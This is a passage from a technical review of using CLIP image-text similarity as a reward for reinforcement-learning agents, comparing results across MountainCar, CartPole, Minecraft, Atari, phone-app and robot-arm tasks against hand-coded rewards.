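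The correlation and distance measure how well the score separates the goal from everything else, not how well an agent can learn from it. On a track of ten positions with the goal at the end, a score that is flat until it jumps at the goal has a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A score that rises by equal steps along the track has a correlation of 0.52 and a distance of 0.49, although it would guide an agent from the first move. The plotted curves are therefore better evidence than the correlation of how well an agent can learn from the score.

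### Are cartoon graphics to blame?

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that agents failed in the default MountainCar because it looks too abstract. A simple line drawing is unlike most of the captioned images in CLIP's training data. The two versions differ only in how the simulator draws them, so the rendering does affect the outcome. The weak engine and the long climb can't fully explain the failure, since agents coped with both in the textured version.

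The new textures changed the content of the mountain car image as well as its style. The default image shows a thin curved line on a white background, with a small black car and a yellow flag. People who know the task read the line as a mountain, but it doesn't look like one. The redrawn scene contains a mountain, and the researchers designed it to look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain". CLIP may simply have needed a recognisable mountain, realistic or not. A flat cartoon mountain would test whether realism mattered, but Rocamonde and colleagues compared only the default and realistic scenes.

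CartPole is evidence against the strong form of their explanation, that CLIP rewards are only meaningful in environments that are "photorealistic enough". CLIP's score worked there without any new textures, even though the default image, a brown stick on a black box, is about as abstract as the default MountainCar. This result fits their conclusion only if that image counts as photorealistic.

Their test on a simulated humanoid supports their claim better. The success rate for kneeling rose from 36 to 91 percent when the researchers gave the body and background more realistic colours, and a better camera position then raised it to 100 percent. The humanoid has the same shape in both versions, so the new colours didn't supply a missing object as the mountain textures did. They may still have helped by making the limbs stand out from the floor.

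Poor spatial reasoning might also explain the failure on the untextured MountainCar. In their conference slides, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell describe the plain score as good at telling nouns apart but bad at spatial relationships. "At the peak of the mountain" is a spatial relationship, whereas "upright" describes how one object looks. However, the textured MountainCar succeeded with the same goal sentence, which weakens this explanation. Photographs of cars on summits are also common, so CLIP may match the whole scene without identifying where the car is.

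*ARM-FM* (2025) later tested the CLIP reward with goal-baseline regularization on MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles drawn as coloured tiles, and the agent made no progress on any task. The authors suspect both weak spatial reasoning and abstract graphics, but this test can't separate these explanations because MiniGrid tasks require spatial reasoning and are drawn abstractly.

Huang and colleagues also used MiniGrid, but trained CLIP further on the task before testing how well it matched behaviour to instructions. It scored about 0.7 or higher on all four of their measures, so tile graphics alone don't prevent CLIP from working after enough training on them. They also tried X-CLIP, a related model made for video, and thought that "cartoonish" environments might explain its poor results. Ordinary CLIP did far better in the same environment, so the graphics can't be the only cause.

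These results favour a weaker version of the original explanation, in which CLIP has to recognise what the goal names and realistic textures are one way to make it recognisable. CLIP can recognise a pole drawn as a plain stick but not a mountain drawn as a single line.

### Repeating the CartPole result

At least two other groups have repeated the CartPole test with the same goal sentence. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used the CLIP score as a baseline for their own method, in which a larger model compares pairs of images and a separate network learns a reward from those comparisons. They ran each method five times on seven tasks. CLIP solved only CartPole, which they call the easiest of the seven.

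*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports the same CartPole result, with the CLIP reward reaching a 100 percent success rate in all three runs, counting the best saved version of each agent. Neither group says outright whether a fall ended the episode. In the trial by Chen and colleagues it probably didn't. Their hand-coded reward is minus the angle of the pole, so if a fall ended the episode, an agent could reduce its total penalty by falling early. Yet agents trained on that reward also succeeded every time.

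Chen and colleagues used a CLIP model with 0.43 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the humanoid task of Rocamonde and colleagues, only the largest of four CLIP models taught the agent to kneel, and the other three had a success rate of zero. Balancing a pole evidently requires a much less capable encoder. Model size may also affect whether agents exploit the score. In early experiments with smaller CLIP models, Lindner and colleagues saw behaviour that looked like exploitation, and it disappeared with larger models.

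Chen and colleagues also tested how well CLIP can rank frames. Given 100 pairs of CartPole images, it correctly identified whether the second was better in 67 percent of cases, where guessing gives 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, managed 91 percent. Despite CLIP's ranking errors, the agents trained with its score never failed.

The test itself may be part of the reason. Half of the pairs are labeled "not better", including pairs with no visible difference, but one image will almost always have a slightly higher similarity score than the other. Training also tolerates more error than ranking. The agent needs the total score over an episode to be higher when the pole stays up than when it falls, even if the score can't distinguish one degree of tilt from two. Small errors largely cancel in that total if they don't depend on what the agent does.

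Wang and colleagues gave the policy four exact numbers from the simulator: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. CLIP used the images only to compute the reward. This allows a fair comparison of rewards, since every method gets the same input, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn the task from a camera alone, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues' agents had to.

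### From a pole to a robot arm

In CartPole, almost everything that changes in the picture is part of the pole or the cart. The side view shows the pole's full angle, and nothing passes in front of it. When a robot arm reaches for a block, the picture changes a great deal before the block moves, and the gripper often covers the block once it does. A score that follows the most visible change will therefore track the goal in CartPole but may track the arm in a manipulation task.

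The goals also differ. "Pole vertically upright on top of the cart" could be the caption of a photograph. Chen and colleagues wrote all their robot goals for CLIP as statements that something is already done, because they found that this suits the way CLIP learned. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the finished state instead of giving a command. But rewording is of limited help when a task is about position. "The green cube is in the hole" is a good caption, but a cube beside the hole looks very similar and would have nearly the same caption.

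For their robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the images, started the gripper near the object and centred the camera on it. They still solved none of the tasks with the CLIP score.

In the humanoid trials, CLIP rewards needed a large visible change to work reliably, even with one body, a fixed camera and a goal that fits in a caption. Rocamonde and colleagues got 100 percent success for kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position, but 64 percent for standing with hands on hips and zero for standing with arms crossed. They think both standing poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell the difference. In many manipulation tasks, the finished state differs from the unfinished one even less, by a few centimetres in the position of a small object.

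## Video games and screen goals

Nobody appears to have published even an informal trial of unmodified CLIP as the reward for an Atari game. The closest test is in Minecraft, where agents trained with the plain CLIP reward failed all eight tasks that also had a hand-coded reward. CLIP models did better at detecting whether an agent had opened the right app on a phone, using a formula that scores the goal relative to wrong captions.

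### Atari with trained encoders

Researchers rewarded an Atari agent for matching sentences before CLIP existed. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language* (2017), an agent worked through a list of written instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The agent got a bonus whenever a model classified the current instruction as completed. The agent scored 3,500 points, compared with 2,500 for the best agent then posted on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. But that model had learned from frames of the game, so the reward wasn't zero-shot.

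Huang and colleagues used CLIP in the same game. They fine-tuned it on about 300 examples of expert play paired with instructions, then added its score for the latest frame to the game's own reward. On a measure that combines the success rates for all the instructions, the agent got 0.142, compared with 0.151 for an agent without the CLIP score and 0.174 for one with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents collected CLIP rewards even for falling off cliffs, and they tended to move in a rewarded direction instead of making the well-timed jumps the instructions required.

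The system moved to the next instruction in the list once the rewards for the current one added up to 2.0. This probably made the problem worse, because an agent could get past an instruction by collecting small rewards for near misses.

The same method halved the score in MiniGrid, from 24.9 to 12.4, and lowered it from 16.8 to 9.4 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The drop in Crafter may not be due to CLIP alone, because the fixed instructions didn't cover what to do when zombies attack, which the researchers found held agents back. The agents did badly even though about 98 percent of the rewards that CLIP gave on test recordings from Crafter were correct. Huang and colleagues attributed this to agents in training meeting situations unlike those in the recordings.

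If further training on the game wasn't enough, the released version of CLIP would probably do no better, but that is a guess. Research on much newer models doesn't settle the question. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on choosing moves, not on scoring another agent's frames. Agents trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games with a comparison.

### Minecraft with unmodified CLIP

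*MineDojo* (2022) reports a direct trial of OpenAI's released CLIP on twelve Minecraft tasks. The main comparison was with MineCLIP, a version that the researchers had trained further on 640,000 short clips of gameplay and the speech that went with them. MineCLIP scores 16 frames at a time. One variant simply averages the frames, and the other takes their order into account. These are the success rates for eight of the tasks, in percent, averaged over three runs:

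| Task | Success signal only | Hand-coded reward | Unmodified CLIP | MineCLIP, order ignored | MineCLIP, order used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 64.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 80.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 47.3 |
| Find a Nether portal | – | – | 26.3 | 89.8 | 37.4 |
| Find an ocean | – | – | 9.9 | 54.3 | 33.4 |
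| Dig a hole | – | – | 0.0 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| Lay a carpet | – | – | 0.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

Unmodified CLIP also scored zero on the four tasks left out here. The spider result is the most damaging, because agents told only at the end whether they had won still succeeded 47.8 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that CLIP's score is worse than no guidance because Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real animals.

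CLIP had some success in finding portals and oceans, where the agent only has to bring something large into view, but even there it was unreliable. The ocean task averaged 9.9 percent with a standard deviation of 14.1, which would fit one run reaching about 30 percent and the other two scoring zero. The last four tasks also had no exact test of success, so success was measured with MineCLIP. This may overstate the performance of the agents trained on MineCLIP, since the same model was used to train and evaluate them.

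The researchers also asked people to label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each of those four tasks, and compared the labels with CLIP's classifications. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of episodes CLIP classified as successes that really were successes with the share of real successes it found. CLIP scored 98.4 for oceans, 80.6 for holes, 54.1 for carpets and 48.7 for portals. Labelling every episode a success would have scored 66.7, so CLIP did worse than that on carpets and portals. The F1 scores were a poor guide to whether an agent could learn from CLIP's reward, since agents trained on it did best at the portal task and no agent learned to dig a hole.

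### A yes-or-no reward from wrong captions

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got better results with a different formula. They trained agents in two settings. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone operated by touching, swiping and typing, the goal was to open a particular app. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the goal was to find an object, lift it, or put it near another one. Their CLIP models used different encoder designs from OpenAI's but had not been trained on either setting, so the rewards were zero-shot.

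The reward works like this:

1. Before training, draw some wrong captions at random from the other goals that are possible in the setting, and keep them fixed.
2. After each action, compute the cosine similarity between the new frame and every caption, including the goal.
3. Turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called the softmax.
4. If the goal's probability is above a threshold $\beta$, pay a reward of 1 and end the episode. Otherwise pay 0.

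With $s_g$ for the similarity to the goal and $s_l$ for the similarity to caption $l$, the goal's probability is

$$p=\frac{e^{s_g/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}}$$

where the sum includes the goal. This is nearly the calculation that CLIP performs in its own training, with the temperature $\tau$ that the plain reward leaves out.

In an invented example, the goal is to open Gmail, $\tau$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.9. With Gmail open, the frame's similarity to the goal is 0.27, and its similarities to three wrong captions are 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22. The goal's probability is then 0.93, which is above $\beta$, so the agent gets a reward of 1. On the home screen, the similarity to the goal is 0.24, and the similarities to the wrong captions are 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. The goal's probability is then 0.37, which is below $\beta$, so the reward is 0. The plain reward would have differed much less between the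 two screens, at 0.27 and 0.24.

Anything that raises all four similarities equally, such as a brighter screen, leaves the probability unchanged. The agent also has no incentive to stay beside the goal, because it receives no reward there.

The formula also has drawbacks. It ignores how good the match is in absolute terms, so a frame that scores 0.17 for the goal caption and 0.14, 0.13 and 0.12 for the wrong ones also gets a probability of 0.93, even though it matches no caption well. The reward also depends on which wrong captions are used. If the goal is to lift a mug and the wrong captions mention only other objects, a mug standing on the table may earn the reward. Like a hand-coded stacking reward that stays at zero until the blocks are in place, the formula gives no guidance on the way to the goal.

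### What happened to the true reward

Baumli and colleagues trained agents only on this reward and tracked the true reward, which the simulator could compute. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward in each group of tasks but stayed lower by a consistent margin, which the researchers attribute to CLIP's mistakes. They saw no case where the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising, at least within the length of training they could run.

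The CLIP reward curve comes from the goals used in training, while the true reward curve comes from goals held back for testing, so part of the gap between them may reflect the difficulty of new goals. As the CLIP model was scaled from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on stored Playhouse recordings and also produced better agents, whereas in Minecraft accuracy and agent performance didn't match.

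The trial doesn't compare the formula with the plain CLIP reward, so it can't show how much the wrong captions and the threshold contributed. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a threshold may help in some environments. When they gave their CLIP reward only once, after the score passed a threshold, the MiniGrid result rose from 12.4 to 31.2, above the 24.9 for agents without CLIP, but the change made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge.

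### Describing the finished screen

Baumli and colleagues compared four wordings of the goal for their phone tasks: "Open [app]", "Open the [app] app", "Screenshot of [app]" and "Screenshot of [app] on Android". The more descriptive and specific wordings produced better agents. The researchers think that describing the finished state works better with CLIP than using a verb like "open", because CLIP learned from captions. Chen and colleagues think the same about their robot goals.

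The goal of opening an app is unusually well suited to scoring from a single frame. The open app fills the screen with nothing in front of it, and its name is often visible. CLIP can use that name because it matches written words as well as objects. *CLIP meets GamePhysics* (2022), which used CLIP to search gameplay videos for bugs, found that a search for "a blue car" can return a video just because those words appear on the screen.

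This could also be a loophole. An agent that can type might enter "Gmail" in a search box and collect the reward without opening Gmail. Baumli and colleagues didn't report anything like this, but their tasks make it easy to open the real app. On a harder screen task, such as sending a particular message, typing the right words might be much easier than doing the task.

### CoinRun and the mazes

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, used the CLIP score to label recordings of expert play. In the recordings of CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that copies the expert may learn to run right and ignore the coin. The researchers tested for this by moving the coin to random places.

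CLIP scored every frame of the expert recordings against the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin". Each frame's total was the sum of the scores from that frame to the end of the recording. The policy learned to predict the expert's next action from the recent frames and this total. In a new level, it started with a high target total and updated it with the score of each new frame. The policy did not learn by trial and error, so it had no opportunity to search for frames that CLIP wrongly scores highly.

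The table shows each success rate as a percentage of an expert's success rate. The first column is for InstructRL, a policy that receives the instruction as text but no CLIP score.

| Test | InstructRL | Frozen CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | lower than frozen CLIP | 63.3 | 72.4 |
| CoinRun, blue gem instead of coin | 64.0 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Maze, red diagonal line among similar objects | 21.2 | 33.3 | 38.4 |

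Without fine-tuning, CLIP beat InstructRL in every game test. Its score generally rose as the expert approached the goal, and using the sentence worked about as well as using a goal image from the test level. CLIP did much better with sentences here than in the simulated kitchen, where it had to tell an open door from a closed one. Finding a coin or a gem mostly requires recognising an object.

Fine-tuning CLIP on the expert recordings added nine points for the moved coin but only two for the gem, where the fine-tuned version's results varied by nearly seven points between runs. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model from scratch on the same few hundred recordings. With its rewards, the agent reached 62.5 percent for the moved coin, almost the same as with frozen CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. On the training levels, the agent did worse with the smaller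 model than with frozen CLIP (77.1 percent against 89.6).

Frozen CLIP lost its advantage when Kim and colleagues switched to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cup from an unfamiliar part of the table. It did about as well as a method that used no text. Fine-tuned CLIP raised the success rate from 20.4 to 50.9 percent. The researchers think the arm needs finer control than the games do.

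### Why one frame is often not enough

The object that matters in a game can be tiny. An Atari frame has 160 × 210 pixels, and the ball in Pong covers about 8 of them, or 0.02 percent, so moving it probably changes CLIP's score very little. Kim and colleagues rendered their games at a higher resolution for CLIP, but a sharper Pong frame would still be nearly all background.

An alternative is to change what the object looks like, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with the textures in MountainCar. *CLIP-Guided RL*, a University of Tartu student project by Vaiciukevičius, Yarish and colleagues, suggested pasting a picture of a cat over the spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a game about landing between two flags. They reasoned that CLIP had probably not been trained on such plain graphics but would recognize a cat. The picture moves and turns with the spacecraft, and the physics stays the same. The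 project's code page describes the method but gives no scores, so it only illustrates the idea. A cat might help CLIP find the spacecraft, but a single frame still can't show whether it is landing softly or about to crash.

A game's score is often a number in a corner of the screen, and the reward should be higher for 20 points than for 19. CLIP can match written words, but the similarity it computes between the screen and the prompt "a high score" may not rise with each point.

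Many game goals are events, which may leave little trace in the picture. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and hitting a car is a mistake even if the next frame looks normal. The Minecraft results suggest that the order of frames can matter a great deal. MineCLIP's success rate for milking a cow was 64.5 percent when it used frame order and 6.5 percent when it didn't. Ignoring the order worked better for finding a portal, which only requires a view of the portal. It also worked better for fighting zombies, so the pattern isn't perfect.

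*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the reward as a short program instead of matching pictures. The model was given a description of an Atari game and a list of its objects. For Freeway, the program rewards moving up the screen and reaching the top, and subtracts for collisions. Agents trained on these programs did nearly as well as agents trained on the game's own score in Freeway and Seaquest. In Pong, they improved but fell short. A description in words can therefore be enough to specify an Atari goal, but the programs read the exact position of every object from the game's memory, information that a CLIP reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

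## Pushing, stacking and placing: the first test against hand-coded rewards

The pendulum goal involved a single object, but a robot arm usually has to place one object relative to another. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained simulated arms on three such tasks, and the plain CLIP reward failed on all of them. The researchers then used CLIP only to find the objects in the image, wrote rules for the relations between them, and trained a second model on the captions those rules produced. Agents trained on the second model's reward did as well as agents trained on hand-coded rewards.

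### Three tasks and five rewards

A simulated Sawyer arm had to push a blue puck close to a yellow one. In two separate tasks, a simulated Fetch arm had to stack a yellow block on a red one and place the yellow block to the right of the red one. For the CLIP rewards, the researchers worded each goal as a description of a picture, such as "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block".

All three hand-coded rewards paid 1 at every step at which the objects were in the right arrangement and 0 otherwise.

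Two of the other rewards came from earlier research. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which learns a reward from examples of the desired end state, without demonstrations of how to reach it. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained their version as a classifier on pictures of the finished and unfinished task, and it gave a reward of 1 whenever it classified the current frame as finished. The curiosity reward followed *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). As on the pendulum, it is higher in situations that the agent can't predict and doesn't depend on any goal.

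| Reward | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | True positions of the objects | Standard for comparison |
| VICE | Pictures of the finished task | About the same as hand-coded |
| Curiosity | Camera images | Learned pushing, then started separating the pucks; failed the other two |
| Plain CLIP | Camera images, goal sentence | Failed all three |
| Full model | Camera images, goal sentence, object names, written rules | About the same as hand-coded |

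The curiosity agent's behaviour makes sense because its reward doesn't specify a goal. Once the agent can predict what happens when the pucks meet, the reward doesn't favour keeping them together over pulling them apart.

### Close, but not too close

The dip mentioned earlier comes from a short series of pictures that Mahmoudieh and colleagues scored against "yellow object close to a blue object". The score rises as the blue object approaches the yellow one and falls only in the last picture, where the two objects are closest.

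Suppose the five positions have invented scores of 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.25. An agent that holds the objects at the fourth position for 100 steps earns 27, while one that holds them at the fifth, where the task is complete, earns 25. Early in training, the score rises as the agent moves toward the goal. Later, if the agent happens to push the puck all the way, its reward falls, so the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to stop short, and more training reinforces this.

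The harm a dip does depends on where it starts. If the hand-coded rule already counted the fourth position as "close", the agent would pass the test despite the dip. The agents failed, so either the dip began too early or something else was also wrong with the score. The researchers don't say what caused the dip. One guess is that CLIP doesn't distinguish two touching objects from a single object in two colours.

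Placing has a more basic problem. Both blocks are visible before the arm moves, so a score that depends only on which objects are present starts near its maximum. Such a score doesn't distinguish a yellow block to the left of a red one from a yellow block to its right, because both scenes match the same nouns.

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) measured this weakness on computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. In the version most like a reward, CLIP had to pick which of two pictures matched a phrase such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder". Six CLIP models scored between 48.9 and 51.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. When the two pictures differed in which objects they contained, the same models scored between 94 and 97 percent.

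So an agent trained to place the block on the right would earn roughly the same reward for placing it on the left. Any small differences in score come from things like lighting and the angle of the arm, and the agent will learn to optimize for those instead.

### Where the position goes

Captions give CLIP little training signal for telling left from right. *What's left can't be right* (2023) reports that only about one in 500 captions in COCO contains either word. The captions that do are often ambiguous, because a person's left is the viewer's right. CLIP wasn't trained on COCO, but people who caption pictures on the internet are unlikely to be more careful.

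Even so, CLIP's image encoder doesn't discard the positions altogether. It first computes features for each small patch of the picture, then pools them into one vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested for left-right information at both stages in ten CLIP-type encoders. On photographs of two objects, a simple classifier trained on the pooled vector could tell left from right 65 to 94 percent of the time, but similarity to a caption stayed at chance because the caption vectors weren't aligned with the direction that held this information. On artificial pictures, where only the positions of two pasted objects were swapped, the pooled vectors of nine of the ten encoders had lost which object was where, though the patch features still contained it.

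This is good support for a repair that goes back to the patch features, which Mahmoudieh and colleagues had done four years earlier.

### From heatmap to caption to reward

The researchers first collected images by putting the arm and the objects in random positions, letting the arm move at random, and saving the frames. They did not label the frames or select ones that showed a finished task.

To find each object, they used *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for showing which regions of an image lie behind a network's output. Let $S$ be CLIP's similarity between the frame and a phrase such as "red block", and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature $k$ at place $(i,j)$ in the image encoder's last convolutional layer, a grid with $n$ places. Each feature gets a weight, and the weighted features add up to a heatmap:

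$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad H_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if strengthening the feature would make the frame a better match for "red block". The heatmap is therefore bright where such features are strong, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues took its brightest point as the object's position. They had also tried Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, but without further training it didn't detect the blocks as objects.

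Written rules then turned positions into relations. There were nine, covering relations from "on the left of" to "inside of", and some of them used more than one camera view. With $(x_1,y_1)$ for the first object and $(x_2,y_2)$ for the second, *x* increasing to the right and *y* upwards, two of the rules are:

- **The first is on the left of the second** if $x_1<x_2$.
- **The first is on top of the second** if $|x_1-x_2|<\varepsilon_1$ and $y_2<y_1<y_2+\varepsilon_2$.

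The thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ require the first object to be roughly above the second and not too far up. If the red block is at (60, 40), the yellow block is at (62, 55), and the thresholds are 5 and 20, the yellow block counts as on top of the red one. The yellow block also counts as on the right of the red one, since 62 is more than 60 and the rule for "right" ignores height. The words in the captions thus have looser meanings than most people would give them.

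The researchers captioned each frame according to the rule it satisfied, for example "red block on the left of yellow block". They then trained a CLIP-style pair of encoders on the captioned frames, with the same kind of loss as CLIP's. They write that they initialised the encoders with CLIP's weights, but also that training from scratch on the new data worked well, so it is unclear how the final model started. If it started from scratch, CLIP contributed to the reward only by finding the blocks.

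They could have paid the new model's similarity score directly as the reward, but a yes-or-no reward worked better. To avoid having to choose a threshold, they compared the goal sentence $g^+$ with a negative one $g^-$, such as the opposite relation:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the frame matches } g^+ \text{ better than } g^-\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Baumli and colleagues later built their reward for phone screens on much the same comparison, with several wrong captions and a threshold.

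The full model therefore differs from the plain reward in both its training and its formula, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues didn't test the new formula with unmodified CLIP. Results from Subramanian and colleagues suggest that combination would have failed. Given a single picture, CLIP chose correctly between a caption and its opposite 43 to 53 percent of the time.

### As good as the hand-coded reward

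Agents trained with the full model did as well on all three tasks as those trained with the hand-coded reward or VICE, averaged over three random seeds. Three seeds are enough to tell whether agents learned the tasks, but too few to tell whether the full model is slightly worse than the hand-coded reward.

Comparing the rules makes the match less surprising. For stacking, the captioning rule for "on top of" tests nearly the same horizontal and vertical distances as the hand-coded reward. The full model is therefore close to the hand-coded reward, but with positions estimated from images instead of true positions. The experiment shows that CLIP's heatmaps were accurate enough for this, which is useful because measuring positions is the hard part outside a simulator.

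It is unclear whether the second model was needed. The heatmap and the rule could instead run on every frame during training, with a reward of 1 when the rule holds, but Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't report that comparison. Subramanian and colleagues combined CLIP with a rule in a similar way to find the object that a phrase describes. CLIP picked out the candidates for "cat" and "dog", and "left of" was true if the centre of one box lay to the left of the other. Mahmoudieh and colleagues' second model may have helped by averaging out mistakes in the heatmaps, since many correct captions would outweigh a caption that is wrong in one frame.

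The heatmaps can be wrong. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) applied Grad-CAM to a larger CLIP model and a picture of simple shapes. The heatmap for "a green circle" correctly highlighted the circle, but the one for "a green square", which wasn't in the picture, was split between a red square and the green circle. A heatmap always has a brightest point, so if the arm hides the red block, the method may well report the yellow block's position instead. The order of the steps gives some protection, because the errors enter while the arm is moving at random, before any agent could be rewarded for causing them.

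Taking the brightest point is also a crude way to read a heatmap. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou averaged all the patch positions, weighting each by how well the patch matches the object's name, and this beat the brightest point on average in all four of their benchmarks. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the type that Mahmoudieh and colleagues used for their heatmaps, it raised accuracy on left and right from 51.5 to 83.8 percent in a search through about 118,000 photographs. The method needs only the names of the two objects and the relation, without caption rules or further training.

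### Can captions teach the relation?

The second model's success might suggest that CLIP only lacked captions containing "left" and "right". *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) found some support for this using images that were rows of ten pixels, with each object filling one pixel. Small CLIP-style models trained on captions such as "3 is on the left of 7" learned the relation and applied it to pairs of objects they had never seen together. Training on more kinds of object helped a great deal, but adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

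The same treatment failed on photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, in some cases with a true spatial relation in every caption. The models averaged 50.0 percent accuracy on left and right. Their text vectors for "left" and "right" remained almost identical, because captions use the two words in the same contexts and the nouns are usually enough to match an image to its caption during training. Putting each caption's exact opposite in the same batch didn't help, although the nouns should then no longer have been enough. Three attempts at fine-tuning an existing model didn't help either.

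The results probably conflict because the models were tested on different ranges of scenes. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained and used their model in one simulated scene with a few coloured blocks. Many of the captions in a batch would have named the same two blocks and differed only in the relation, so the model couldn't match captions to images by the nouns alone. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested their models on photographs of objects and rooms unlike the training images. A reward for one table only has to work in that scene, but Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models can't be expected to understand "left of" in another kitchen.

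### A new colour of block

Training a new agent for every sentence is slow, so Mahmoudieh and colleagues also tried to train a single policy for many tasks. They combined three relations (left of, right of, on top of) with ordered pairs of three colours (red, green and yellow) to get 18 tasks. They trained one agent per task with the full model's reward, recorded 50 attempts by each, and used behaviour cloning to train one policy on all the recordings. The policy saw the camera image and CLIP's vector for the goal sentence.

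The test used 18 further tasks in which one block was blue, a colour that had never appeared in the policy's training images or sentences. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy that received a task number from 0 to 17 instead of a sentence, and another that received no label. On each blue task, the numbered policy received the number of the training task with the most similar description. For "a blue block on the right of a yellow block", for example, it received the number of the task with a red block on the right of a yellow one.

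The scores below are hand-coded rewards per episode, averaged over 50 runs of each task. The last two columns come from tests where the blocks' starting positions varied twice as much as in training.

| Policy receives | Training tasks | Blue tasks | Training tasks, wider starts | Blue tasks, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sentence | 29.9 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 15.7 |
| Task number | 26.7 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 11.7 |
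| No label | 17.9 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

The standard errors are all close to 1, so the sentence's lead on the blue tasks is larger than chance would explain. The policy without a label does better than expected because it has learned to arrange the blocks, and the arrangement is sometimes the right one.

The scores are low in absolute terms. An episode lasts at most 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step in the goal arrangement, so a score of 22.4 means the blocks were in the right place for about 22 steps on average. That could come from fast success in a quarter of the episodes or slow success in most of them, and the researchers don't report success rates. The task number was also a weak baseline. The network received it as a single quantity, which placed task 7 between tasks 6 and 8 even though the order is arbitrary. A separate input for each task would have been fairer.

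The blue tasks provide little evidence about CLIP as a reward, since the policy learned by copying and no reward model guided it on those tasks. CLIP's encoding of "blue block" as the same sort of phrase as "red block" carried over, and the relations had all appeared in training.

### How much "zero-shot" covers

Mahmoudieh and colleagues use "zero-shot" in their title with some justification, since their agents learned without demonstrations, goal images or a reward from the environment. The frames used for the second model came from random movement, and no person had to look at them.

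But the method relies on a good deal of advance knowledge about the tasks. The researchers assume access to the noun phrases that the user will put in the goal. They wrote the nine rules by hand, chose the thresholds, and trained the reward model on pictures from the same simulated scene in which the agents would work. If zero-shot means keeping CLIP's released weights, only the plain reward was zero-shot, and it failed. The full model is better described as a way to build a reward without human labels. Once it exists, a user can ask for any listed relation between the named objects without further training, but a new relation needs a new rule and another round of training.

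A rule about the positions of two objects can't specify whether a door is closed or which way up a cup is, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues list poses and closed doors among the goals their method doesn't cover. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, designed their method for changes in an object's appearance and left out changes in its position. Together, the two methods cover much of what a robot arm does in a kitchen.

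### The charge of complexity

Rocamonde and colleagues credit this work as the first to use CLIP rewards and written goals successfully in robotic manipulation. They also cite it as an example of "complex ad-hoc procedures" for extracting rewards from models like CLIP, and argue that simple techniques work well if the model is capable enough.

The description is accurate, since heatmaps, nine rules, a caption generator and a second model are a lot of components for a reward that was supposed to need only one sentence. It is weaker as a criticism, because Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried the simple technique first and it failed on every manipulation task. Rocamonde and colleagues succeeded on tasks that involved a pole, a car or the poses of a single body. None required the agent to arrange two loose objects, so their results don't show that the extra components were unnecessary.

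Rocamonde and colleagues could reply that the model was too small. Mahmoudieh and colleagues drew their heatmaps with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and probably used it for the plain reward too. That version also failed to teach the humanoid to kneel, a task that the largest model solved. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that limited spatial reasoning causes some failures, but they expect larger models to overcome most such limits.

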